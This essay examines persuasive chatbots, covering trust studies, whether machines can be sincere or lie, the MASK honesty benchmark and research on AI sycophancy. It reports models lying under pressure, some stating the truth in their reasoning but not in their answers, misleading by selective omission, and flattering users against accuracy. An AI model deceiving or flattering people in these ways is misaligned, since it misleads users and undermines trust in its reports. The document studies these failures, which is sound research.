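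Trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check, and not among those who just saw the warning icon. This suggests that small print saying a chatbot can make mistakes may not be enough either. Nearly half of the participants checked when it was optional, but they may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the result for the compulsory button is better evidence that checking itself reduces misplaced trust. People might come to find a compulsory check a nuisance and click through it, which a study with one question per person couldn't detect.

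A button like this works well for a claim about ginger and chemotherapy, but less well against a chatbot that misleads people with true statements. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations where the claims promoting a conspiracy theory were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. If the campaign's chatbot uses accurate figures selectively, the baker could check every one and find no errors. A better tool would also show her the strongest evidence on the other side.

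### Why the results conflict

Four of the studies compare AI with human advisers, and between them they found almost every combination of attitude and influence:

| Study | Attitude to the advisers | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Rated the AI as more reliable | AI had more |
| Maier and colleagues | Rated the AI as more trustworthy | No clear difference |
| Musso | Slightly preferred humans | No clear difference |
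| *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* | Mostly chose the human | AI had more |

The tasks explain much of this. The advisers in the quiz experiments had to disagree with the participant on the question that counted, so they had plenty of room to change the answer. The advisers in the donation experiment had no side to argue for. How much participants already knew also differed between the tasks. Someone guessing at a physics question knows little that would counter a confident explanation, but most people have a fair idea of what £97 is worth to them.

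Stakes probably matter less than one might expect. Real money alone doesn't explain why donations stayed the same, because the investors also had real money at stake and moved almost halfway towards the advice. The flood budget was imaginary and nobody lost anything by rejecting it, so that study may exaggerate how readily people would side with an AI against experts in real life.

The results also depend on how researchers measure influence. In the flood study, the assistant's style changed people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory had much smaller effects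 on posting, even with models that substantially raised belief. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe privately, so a study that counted only posts would make misleading chatbots look fairly harmless.

The word "trust" also covers different attitudes. Costello and colleagues asked about AI in general, Maier and colleagues about a particular adviser, and Musso about a choice between two kinds of adviser. A person could distrust AI companies and prefer human advisers but still find a chatbot's last answer sensible, and that may be enough for the chatbot to persuade them.

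### What a trust rating can show

People who trust AI more seem to be easier to persuade, so trust ratings can help identify who is most at risk from a misleading system. When users learn whether a system's answers were right, their ratings can also reflect how well it performs. In the first quiz experiment, participants learned the correct answers and rated the always-right assistant 4.1 out of 7 for reliability and the always-wrong one 2.5. In the second experiment, participants got no feedback, and the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that was not statistically significant.

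A rating is evidence of trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy system would have scored lower. If users would give an honest chatbot and a dishonest one the same average rating of 5 out of 7, a score of 5 can't help us distinguish between them, however many people are surveyed. The conspiracy experiments came close to this, since people trusted AI about as much after it had misled them as after it had argued against a false theory.

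Users may even give better ratings for the wrong behaviour. In the donation experiment, the more an adviser seemed to agree with people's initial plans, the less manipulative they thought it was. This was equally true of human and AI advisers. A deployer that adjusts its chatbot to get better trust ratings could therefore make it agree with users more often, which doesn't help a user who is about to make a bad decision.

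The quiz experiments suggest that people can adjust their trust quite quickly when somebody shows them the right answers. On many of the subjects persuasive systems address, nobody can show them the right answers in time. The baker might learn within a minute that the chatbot got a tax rate wrong, but she may need years to find out how the tax affects her bakery, and she will have voted before then.

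## What sincerity can mean for a machine

The baker can't wait years to find out whether the chatbot's arguments were good. If a human canvasser gave her figures she couldn't check, she might ask instead whether the canvasser was sincere. But "sincere" has two meanings in the debate about persuasive technology, and a system can be sincere in one sense but not the other.

### Two demands that share a name

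Under Nickel and Spahn's sincerity requirement, a system must promote a value that its user holds or would in principle agree to. This differs from sincerity in the ordinary sense of truthfulness, which requires speakers to mean what they say and not hide their purpose.

Suppose a driver wants to burn less fuel, and his assistant reports that gentle driving saved him €12 this month. The real saving was €4, but the manufacturer inflated the figure to keep him motivated. The assistant promotes a value he holds, so it meets Nickel and Spahn's requirement, but it isn't truthful.

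Now suppose a taxi company installs an assistant that displays correct figures. Its start screen has a notice that it promotes fuel saving to cut the company's costs and ignores arrival times. One driver earns a fixed sum per trip and, even after thinking it over, cares more about finishing trips quickly. This assistant is truthful but fails the requirement.

The taxi driver at least knows what her assistant is for, so she can discount its advice or complain to the company. The first driver can't tell whether saving fuel is worth the extra minutes, because the figure he would use to decide is wrong. An untruthful system therefore makes it harder for users to judge whether it serves their values. Truthfulness alone is not enough, though, since the taxi driver still has to work with a system that ignores what she cares about.

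Truthfulness is also harder to demand of a machine, because it seems to require a speaker who can mean something. Some philosophers think the speaker is someone who builds or deploys the machine. Others think it might be the machine itself, or that there is no speaker.

### The people behind the words

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a simple talking machine cannot be insincere. If its output doesn't match its internal state, the machine has malfunctioned, because it was given no way to try to make anyone believe something it takes to be false.

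Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, accepts that simple programs have no intentions, but argues that their designers can make them insincere. A navigation system's function is to state the fastest route. Suppose a coffee retailer pays the system's engineers to make it misstate that route and send drivers past the retailer's shops. Nobody could explain the false directions without mentioning the design, so Nickel counts them as insincere.

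Nickel uses an example to explain who answers for such speech. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and does the talking, but anyone who wants to know why they bought flour should ask Bart. A machine can likewise compose its own messages as a proxy for a person or company. Nickel thinks law and convention must partly settle whose proxy it is, because companies may try to obscure this. An airline whose automated agent sold tickets at old prices might claim the sales didn't count because they didn't reflect the airline's intentions.

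Löhr objects in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that companies cannot answer for everything a learning chatbot says. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that takes about a year to adapt to its owner. If it orders socks instead of chocolate, Amazon owes the customer a remedy. But if it wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, which warned buyers about early mistakes and doesn't control individual statements. People who assert something normally take on an obligation to their listener to say what is true. Löhr argues that no human being has taken on that obligation in this case.

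Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, raise the related problem that when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot a question, it is hard to name anyone on whose behalf the chatbot replies.

These objections are weaker for persuasive systems, because someone has usually chosen the system's aim. The campaign deployed its chatbot to argue for the tax to voters, so it can hardly excuse a false claim about the tax as it might excuse a mistake about the weather.

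But Nickel's account still has trouble with the case of the retired user who read that the tax would raise her pension. Nobody at the campaign meant to mislead her, so on this account the message was false but not insincere, even if the chatbot had learned to send such messages because they won people over. Such messages would become insincere if the staff found out and decided to leave the chatbot as it was. A deployer could then avoid insincerity by not looking at what its chatbot says, so a sensible standard would also require deployers to check.

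### Whether the machine itself can lie

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) asks whether the ordinary concept of lying applies to machines. In a typical lie, someone says something they believe to be false, intending to deceive. Kneer thinks a robot can store information and represent a statement as true or false, which may be enough for the belief condition. A robot can also have goals, so something like an intention to deceive seems possible.

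In his experiment, 333 Americans read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. In one version she was there, and 92% of participants said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. They also blamed both equally. In another version, the manager had left without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true. In that case, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant.

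Kneer's participants didn't have to decide whether a robot can have beliefs, because the story described what Ken, the robot, thought. The experiment shows that people readily call a robot a liar when they accept such a description, but it doesn't show that any real machine has beliefs.

Williams and Bayne describe more direct evidence that some language models have internal states that seem to work somewhat like beliefs. Researchers have found patterns in these models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. When they altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only partly, and they call what she does "proto-assertion".

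A more difficult objection is that a chatbot has nothing at stake when it speaks. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it for false ones. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough reports. It meets the first two conditions, but it would be strange to say that it makes assertions. Chatbots also change in response to people's ratings during training, but Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current ones have interests that a bad reputation could harm.

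The main difference between the campaign's chatbot and a canvasser seems to be whose reputation is at risk. A canvasser who says "you have my word" risks her own reputation with the baker. If the chatbot generates the same sentence, any reputation at risk is the campaign's.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models understand about this link between asserting and believing, using a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies believing it. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the first part aloud from a worksheet.

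The researchers gave 12 models sentences of this kind based on 200 different statements. Overall, the models judged these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. The models also accepted the sentences more often when the speaker was reading aloud, by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning on and 40 with it off.

However, the models didn't seem to reach these judgments by thinking about the speaker. Zheng and colleagues asked them what a speaker could say in various situations and, separately, which situations a given sentence could come from. The answers often didn't match. Some models mentioned Moore in most of their written reasoning, which suggests they were recalling a known puzzle. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The speaker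 in the test was a fictional character, so the test doesn't show whether models apply the requirement to themselves. But the results are a reason not to treat a chatbot's fluent remarks about honesty as evidence that it is honest.

### If nobody is speaking

The philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks that people who talk to chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe, treating the chatbot as a character who can make assertions, much as a child treats a cardboard box as a fire engine. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti uses Habermas's theory to argue that chatbots are not proper communicative agents, because they adapt to what users write but don't reflect on norms and change course accordingly. Monti adds that chatbots still affect the people who talk to them.

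If a chatbot is not a speaker, it cannot be truthful, and users can demand only that its output is accurate and that the deployer discloses what the system is for. Regulators could enforce both demands without a theory of machine minds. Löhr objects that this view leaves us with no words for what chatbots do when they seem to promise or apologise, but people already speak loosely about machines, as when they say that a clock tells the time, and they manage well enough.

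A better objection is that accuracy leaves out something users care about. Suppose two chatbots give the baker the same wrong answer about an exemption for small businesses. The first gives everyone that answer, while the second gives it only when working for the campaign and answers correctly in neutral settings. Both made one error with the baker, but the second had the right answer available and gave a false one when the truth was inconvenient. We can describe this difference without deciding whether either chatbot has a mind, and researchers have found a way to measure it.

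### Asking with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. For example, one of the benchmark's factual statements is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A pressure prompt might ask for a speech on behalf of a politician who would like the figure to be below 5%. The researchers also ask the model about the figure three times neutrally. If those answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If the speech contradicts that belief, the test records a lie.

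Honesty is different from accuracy. A model that sincerely gets the poverty rate wrong is inaccurate but honest, while one that knows the rate and misstates it is accurate in its beliefs but dishonest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

Ten prominent models, all since replaced by newer ones, were tested on about 1,500 examples, and the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The researchers then removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its statements had been true. Its replies matched the test's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest.

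The honesty score needs some care, because the test doesn't count evasive answers as lies:

honesty score = 100% − percentage of lies

A model that answers honestly 40 times out of 100, dodges 35 times and lies 25 times scores 75%, because only lies lower the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so it must have dodged, refused or shown no settled belief in more than a quarter of its cases. A dodge leaves the baker uninformed, which is better than being misled, but few people would call it honest.

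The test also combines different kinds of dishonesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. In one, the deployer privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. In another, somebody asks for disinformation. The first resembles the campaign deceiving the baker through its chatbot. In the second, the person asking knows the text is false and, on Nickel's account, is its real author. The model is then helping someone else lie more than lying itself, which is also dangerous but doesn't mislead its own user.

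Newer results vary widely. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%, while Code World Model, a programming model, scored about 45%. Scores were lower when the researchers judged only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Some models may therefore have stated the truth in their reasoning but not in the answer, which is often all that users see.

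*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports raising a Llama model's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote. The improvement was largest for factual questions and smaller for less familiar tasks, such as statistical ones.

A good score may also be weak evidence of honesty in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a game as an impostor, a role that requires deceiving the other players, and found no statistically significant relationship. With only 12 models, though, the study could easily have missed one. Winning also depends on skill, and deceiving people within the rules of a game isn't wrong. A better study for persuasive technology would test whether models with high scores also stay honest through a long sales conversation.

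### Misleading without a false statement

Ren and colleagues deliberately left out cases where a model misleads by withholding information. Those cases matter too, because people can form a false belief without reading a false sentence.

Suppose an office worker asks a model to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, one of which is missing. If the model adds up the other eleven and presents the total without comment, each figure it used may be correct, but the worker will think the total covers the whole year. We can't tell from the omission alone whether the model was concealing the problem or had lost track of it, but the worker would need to know about the missing file either way.

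Withholding information is more clearly insincere when it serves a hidden purpose. Brown (2024), in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, calls persuasion "sneaky" when it is presented as information. On Brown's account, someone who informs selects the evidence that the listener would find relevant, given the listener's own values, and tries to give an accurate and balanced picture, while someone who persuades selects reasons to produce a particular result.

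For example, a leaflet might state that a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The first number is relative to the patient's existing risk and the second is absolute. If 4 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents one:

4 in 1,000 × 25% = 1 in 1,000

A 0.1% risk of liver injury is also 1 in 1,000, so the harm is as likely as the benefit. The leaflet makes the benefit look 250 times as large, although both of its numbers are correct.

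Brown argues that such messages are wrong because they exploit the expectations that make communication possible. A patient whose doctor praises a treatment and mentions no drawbacks will reasonably assume there are none worth mentioning. Buyers expect a used-car salesman to leave out a car's faults, but they expect a friend selling a car to mention them. Brown doesn't conclude that open persuasion is always wrong, and accepts that emergencies might justify more. When it is unclear what listeners expect, Brown thinks communicators should assume they expect balance.

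This describes much of what a persuasive system can do without lying. The campaign's chatbot might offer the baker "five things to know about the new tax" in an even tone. All five could be true, but the campaign chose them because they favour the tax. A notice that the chatbot speaks for the campaign would help, though perhaps not much if the text below it still reads like an encyclopedia.

An auditor could extend the MASK method to such cases by asking the chatbot neutrally for the strongest arguments against the tax, then comparing its answer with what it volunteers to voters. If it can list three serious drawbacks but never mentions them to the baker, its silence isn't due to ignorance. Advocates may leave out such points when everyone knows they are advocates, so the auditor would also have to check whether the chatbot presents itself as one.

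### What developers promise

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its general-access Claude models, directs Claude not to lie, even to spare someone's feelings. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude should not influence people by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. This is close to Baier's test, but it depends on the influencer's discomfort rather than on how the other person would react.

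OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, contains similar rules. The February 2025 version, since revised, says that models should by default not deliberately state falsehoods or withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. They must not steer users towards an agenda of their own. The document also prohibits political manipulation that exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups, but allows general political persuasion.

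These rules fit a chatbot that answers questions better than one that a campaign has set up to argue. Under Anthropic's constitution, writing a one-sided essay on request is not lying, because both parties know that Claude isn't giving its own view, but the baker never asked for a one-sided case. OpenAI's rule against steering concerns the model's own agenda, and the agenda here is the campaign's. When the chatbot uses the baker's worries about the bakery to choose its next argument, it is hard to say whether it is answering her or exploiting her characteristics.

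A published rule gives people something to hold the company to, which Hawley's account of trust requires. It is also some evidence of what the company wants its models to do. But a company can be sincere about its rules and still fail to train a model that follows them in every setting. The adjustments to the Llama model, for example, improved its honesty less on unfamiliar tasks. Training is a different method, but it could have the same weakness.

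The company may therefore be sincere in its commitment without making the chatbot truthful in a new role. A model that is honest in ordinary conversations might be less honest when a campaign tells it to win votes. Instructing it to use only accurate arguments can help, as it did with GPT-4o, but the campaign has to choose to do that.

A developer that knows its honesty training may not carry over to new roles should say so wherever it describes its models as honest, because its own rules forbid misleading people by omission. But few people who talk to a campaign's chatbot would read that warning, so the campaign would have to test the chatbot in its assigned role before telling the baker that she can trust what it says.

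## Whose values a persuasive system must serve

Even if the chatbot told the baker nothing false and never hid its purpose, it would still serve the campaign rather than her. To meet the sincerity requirement that Nickel and Spahn propose, it would have to promote a moral value that she accepts or would in principle accept. Researchers call this agreement between a system and its user "value alignment". The term leaves open what the system should align with, because what people want at a given moment can conflict with their long-term goals, and both can conflict with what is good for them or for everybody else.

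### Wishes, goals, interests and social values

Suppose a driver has decided to use less fuel this year but is late for dinner tonight. At the moment she wants to get there fast, but saving fuel is a goal she endorses when she thinks about it. She also has interests that don't depend on what she has decided, such as staying awake at the wheel. The city wants fewer cars on the ring road at rush hour, which is a social value she may reject.

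A system that followed only people's present wishes would direct someone who is trying to stop drinking to the nearest bar when they crave a drink. A system that served people's interests might protect them better, but somebody else would have to decide what those interests are. Serving the goals that people endorse on reflection partly avoids both problems, though designers can't observe those goals directly and have to ask people about them.

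Goals that the user endorses on reflection meet the sincerity requirement most easily. A driver's wish to reach dinner sooner is hardly a moral value, but she doesn't need to be persuaded to do what she already wants. Interests meet the requirement only if the user would accept them as reasons. An app that urges a smoker to quit fails the requirement if he knows the risks and still prefers smoking after thinking it over, even if quitting would be good for his lungs.

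Social values have to pass the same test. Under this requirement, the city may persuade a driver only if she would agree, once she had heard the arguments, that lighter traffic is worth a slower trip. The social value that Nickel and Spahn want adaptive systems to keep pursuing must therefore be one that users would accept.

Agreeing on values isn't enough, however, because a designer can share all of a user's values while weighing them quite differently.

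### Two routes

Imagine a navigation system that has to choose between two routes. Route A takes 30 minutes and 3.0 litres of fuel, while route B takes 38 minutes and 2.2 litres. On each count, the better route scores 1 and the worse one 0. The system multiplies these scores by the importance of time and fuel and adds them up:

score = weight on time × time score + weight on fuel × fuel score

| | Route A | Route B | Recommendation |
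|---|---|---|---|
| User, who weights time 0.7 and fuel 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
| Designer, who weights time 0.3 and fuel 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |

The user and the designer both care about time and fuel, but they weigh them differently and so choose different routes. If the system uses the user's weights, it recommends the route she would have picked anyway. It can still help, for example by warning her that route A is closed, but it has nothing to persuade her about. If it uses the designer's weights, it would have to persuade her to take a route that fits the designer's priorities better than her own.

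A third possibility is to serve a goal the user has endorsed. Suppose that when she installed the system, she said she wanted to cut her fuel use and would accept slower routes when she had time. On Monday she is late for work, so the system recommends route A. On Saturday she has a free afternoon and is about to take route A out of habit, so the system recommends route B and reminds her of her goal. This goes against her present inclination but serves a purpose she chose. To do this well, the system has to find out whether she is in a hurry, most simply by asking her.

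The scoring also contains a judgment, because the scale records only which route is better, not by how much. Route B would score the same whether it took 31 minutes or 90. It saves 0.8 litres of fuel but takes 8 minutes longer. If fuel costs €2 a litre, the driver saves €1.60, or €12 for each extra hour of her time. She might accept that rate for 8 minutes on a Saturday but refuse it for an hour. A designer who let her set the weights but hid the scale would give her less control than she seemed to have.

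A designer can also produce alignment by changing the user's values. If a year of praise for slow driving lowers the weight she gives to time from 0.7 to 0.3, her values will match the designer's exactly. To judge whether the change is welcome, we would need to know what she valued at the start and whether she would have accepted the influence then.

### Do people trust systems that share their values?

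Frank Verberne, Jaap Ham and Cees Midden reported in 2012 that people trusted driving systems more when the systems shared their goals. One of those goals was safety, so participants may have just preferred safer systems. *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads* repeated the experiment without safety as a goal. The researchers asked 61 people to rank comfort, fuel efficiency and speed, and then to read about three kinds of adaptive cruise control. Some read that the systems ranked the goals in the same order as the participants had, and others read that the systems ranked them in reverse.

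Systems with the same ranking scored 4.40 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.95 for the others. This difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. How much control drivers kept made a bigger difference. A system that only advised them when to brake or accelerate scored 4.78, while one that took over the pedals without giving any information scored 3.65. Participants judged the systems from descriptions, without driving a car.

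*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) tried to match systems to people's values more precisely. 89 participants filled in a questionnaire about ten values, such as security and achievement. Each then played a game about rescuing a hostage, with advice from five artificial agents. The first agent promoted the participant's two most important values, the second the next two, and so on.

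The matching didn't work as planned, because participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore ignored the planned order and compared each person's ratings of similarity and trust, which were moderately correlated (0.46). This doesn't show that similarity caused the trust, since someone who liked an agent's advice may have rated it highly on both. The failed matching also suggests that a designer can't simply give people a values questionnaire and assume that the resulting system will seem to share their values.

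Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, in which 1,000 people in the United Kingdom chatted for a few minutes with a version of GPT-5 about a controversial subject, such as higher taxes for the rich. The researchers told the model which side to take and whether to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion, and found it warmer and more competent. A matching personality didn't help, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

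Participants also thought the model was more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions changed more when it disagreed. This is partly because people who already agree have little reason to change their minds. Some participants with strong opinions might also have given milder answers the second time without any conversation, and the experiment had no comparison group to check this. Still, users seem to be poor judges of which systems are changing their minds, and may be least wary of systems that reinforce what they already think.

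### Whether that trust is warranted

Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, describe similar values as a promising way to get people to trust AI to an appropriate degree. The idea has some merit, since a driver has good reason to take route advice from a friend who weighs time and fuel exactly as the driver does. But that reason holds only to the extent that the friend's values shape the advice, and a company can display its users' values without acting on them. In the cruise control experiment, a printed ranking was enough to raise the ratings.

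Verberne, Ham and Midden have suggested in ERCIM News that self-driving cars could use similarity to their users to gain trust and persuade people to hand over the steering wheel. That might save lives if the cars drive well. But similarity would also persuade people to hand over the wheel to a car that drives badly, because the trust it creates doesn't depend on how well the car drives.

*How does value similarity affect human reliance* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI recommended ethical choices. Participants who disagreed with the AI were more likely to change their decision if its values were similar to theirs. The effect came from the values displayed in its recommendations, not from participants perceiving the AI as similar to them. They may have been responding to the advice itself, which is a better basis for reliance than a feeling that the AI is like them.

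The dissimilar AI nevertheless had more effect on decisions overall. An invented example shows how both results can be true. If a similar AI disagrees with someone on 10 of 100 decisions and changes the person's mind half the time, it changes 5 decisions. If a dissimilar AI disagrees on 40 and changes the person's mind only a quarter of the time, it changes 10. A persuasive system can influence people without sharing their values if it disagrees with them often enough.

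Users may also trust a system for a long time before they notice that its values differ from theirs. In the simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), people whose values differed from their robot's still trusted it when the risk was low, and lost trust mainly when the risk was high. Similarly, a driver might be happy with an assistant for months of ordinary errands and discover only on the way to hospital that it puts saving fuel ahead of saving time. In simulated pairs where both the human and the robot were extremely cautious, trust stayed low even though their values matched, because caution rarely brings short-term benefits and the robot looked timid.

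### An assistant that learns to agree

Nickel and Spahn's remedy for badly guessed values is a system that adapts to its user. An easy way to build one is to record what users like and give them more of it. But people like being told they are right, so such a system may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy was in 11 language models, including GPT-4o. The models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing ones where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The Decoder describes one case in which someone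 hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home because there were no bins. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

In the last of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more justified than those who got criticism, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI's abilities and integrity more, and were more willing to use it again. Some participants across the experiments called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their view.

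Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral AI for comparison because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore can't show whether agreement raised trust or criticism lowered it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that much of the difference comes from criticism, or at least detachment, lowering trust. Its participants gave an AI with an objective manner an average trust rating of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for an ordinary one. Making the AI more sycophantic than usual didn't significantly change the rating. A company that wanted high ratings would therefore have little reason to add flattery or to make its assistant more objective.

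In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

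In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had asked people what kinds of support they wanted, and people valued understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from an AI. So what people choose after a pleasant conversation may differ from what they say they want on reflection, and a system that learns from those choices will drift away from their stated wishes.

The effects also lasted beyond one conversation. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either talked regularly to one of the three AIs or had no AI. Those with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference was small, but a company that measured only how users felt after each conversation would have missed it, because the sycophantic AI did better on that measure.

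Personal attention can encourage trust even without flattery. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) used diaries, interviews and chat transcripts to study 24 people who often turned to AI for emotional support. Personalised replies made the AI feel familiar, which helped people trust it. The replies' personal and positive language also seemed to make them less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine.

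### Examples that always fit

A sycophantic assistant can mislead people without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers what happens when an AI picks examples to fit the user's theory instead of taking them from the world. Suppose someone is trying to find a hidden rule about sequences of numbers. She thinks the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", when it is really "any numbers that go up". A sycophantic AI gives her 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sequences obey the real rule, but they also obey hers, so neither can show her that hers is too narrow.

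Her growing confidence would be reasonable if the examples were random. If only one in ten sequences allowed by the real rule also fitted hers, three fitting random examples in a row would multiply the odds in favour of her rule by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. But the AI chose the examples because they fitted, so they should not have changed the odds. In the experiment, the confidence of people who used an ordinary GPT model rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds.

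The same thing could happen to a driver who believes that fast driving hardly affects her fuel use. An assistant that has learned to please her could mention only the trips that support that belief, such as those with a strong tailwind.

### Evidence that users can cope

The best evidence against these worries comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people faced a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without advice, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

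The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no advice. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would drive them apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less but didn't drive them apart, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable.

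Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the chatbot's information while allowing for its bias. Someone who knows that a friend always agrees with them can likewise still learn from the friend's facts. Two findings support this interpretation. The advice improved accuracy on questions with right answers, and people who used AI every week moved closer together than people who used it less.

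Personal conflicts are probably harder because the AI has heard only one side, so it has few independent facts to offer, and the person it might have defended is absent. The two projects also used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a critical one and did not measure what people would have done without AI. Making people's choices more similar also isn't always an improvement. There is no correct amount to share with a stranger, and an assistant that nudged everybody towards the same amount would replace their values with an average.

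These studies are evidence against systems that adapt to users' approval more than against adaptation itself. A fuel-saving assistant could learn that its driver wants to save fuel except when she is in a hurry, and then tell her that she drove wastefully on a free Saturday. It would be adapting to her goal while criticising her behaviour. A direct test would compare this assistant with one that praised every trip, and ask users some months later which had helped them meet their goals.

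### Locked into old preferences

Close adaptation may cause a different problem when people's values change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. All three work at Google DeepMind. In their model, the assistant keeps a record of its user's values and updates it at every step:

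new record = (1 − λ) × old record + λ × user's current values

The learning rate λ sets how quickly the record changes. Suppose a driver's new job has flexible hours, and her weight on time falls from 0.7 to 0.3. If λ is 0.1, the first update lowers the recorded weight to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The assistant starts recommending route B after seven updates, when the recorded weight falls below 0.5.

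That assumes her new preference stays put. In the model, the assistant also pulls the user back towards its record, with a strength of α, while experience pulls her towards the values that suit her new circumstances, with a strength of w. If circumstances change at a steady rate, she ends up a fixed number of steps behind them:

lag = (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

With λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, a person is 20 steps behind if the assistant has no influence on them, 40 steps behind if its influence (α) is 0.1, and 120 steps behind if it is 0.5. Faster learning shortens the lag. With α at 0.1, raising λ to 0.5 reduces it from 40 steps to 24.

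The user may not notice that the assistant is out of date, because the gap between her values and its record of them depends only on how fast it learns. With λ at 0.1, that gap is 10 steps whether she is 40 or 120 steps behind the world. People in the model decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches them, so they keep using one that is as out of date as they are. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of situation a "trust trap".

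Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape, because it hides part of the mismatch. The model gives the chance of using the assistant as:

chance of use = exp(−γ × (1 − s) × gap²)

In this formula, γ is the user's sensitivity to a mismatch and s is the share of the mismatch that sycophancy conceals. If γ is 5 and the gap is 0.4, the user has a 45% chance of using an honest assistant and a 92% chance of using one that conceals 90% of the mismatch.

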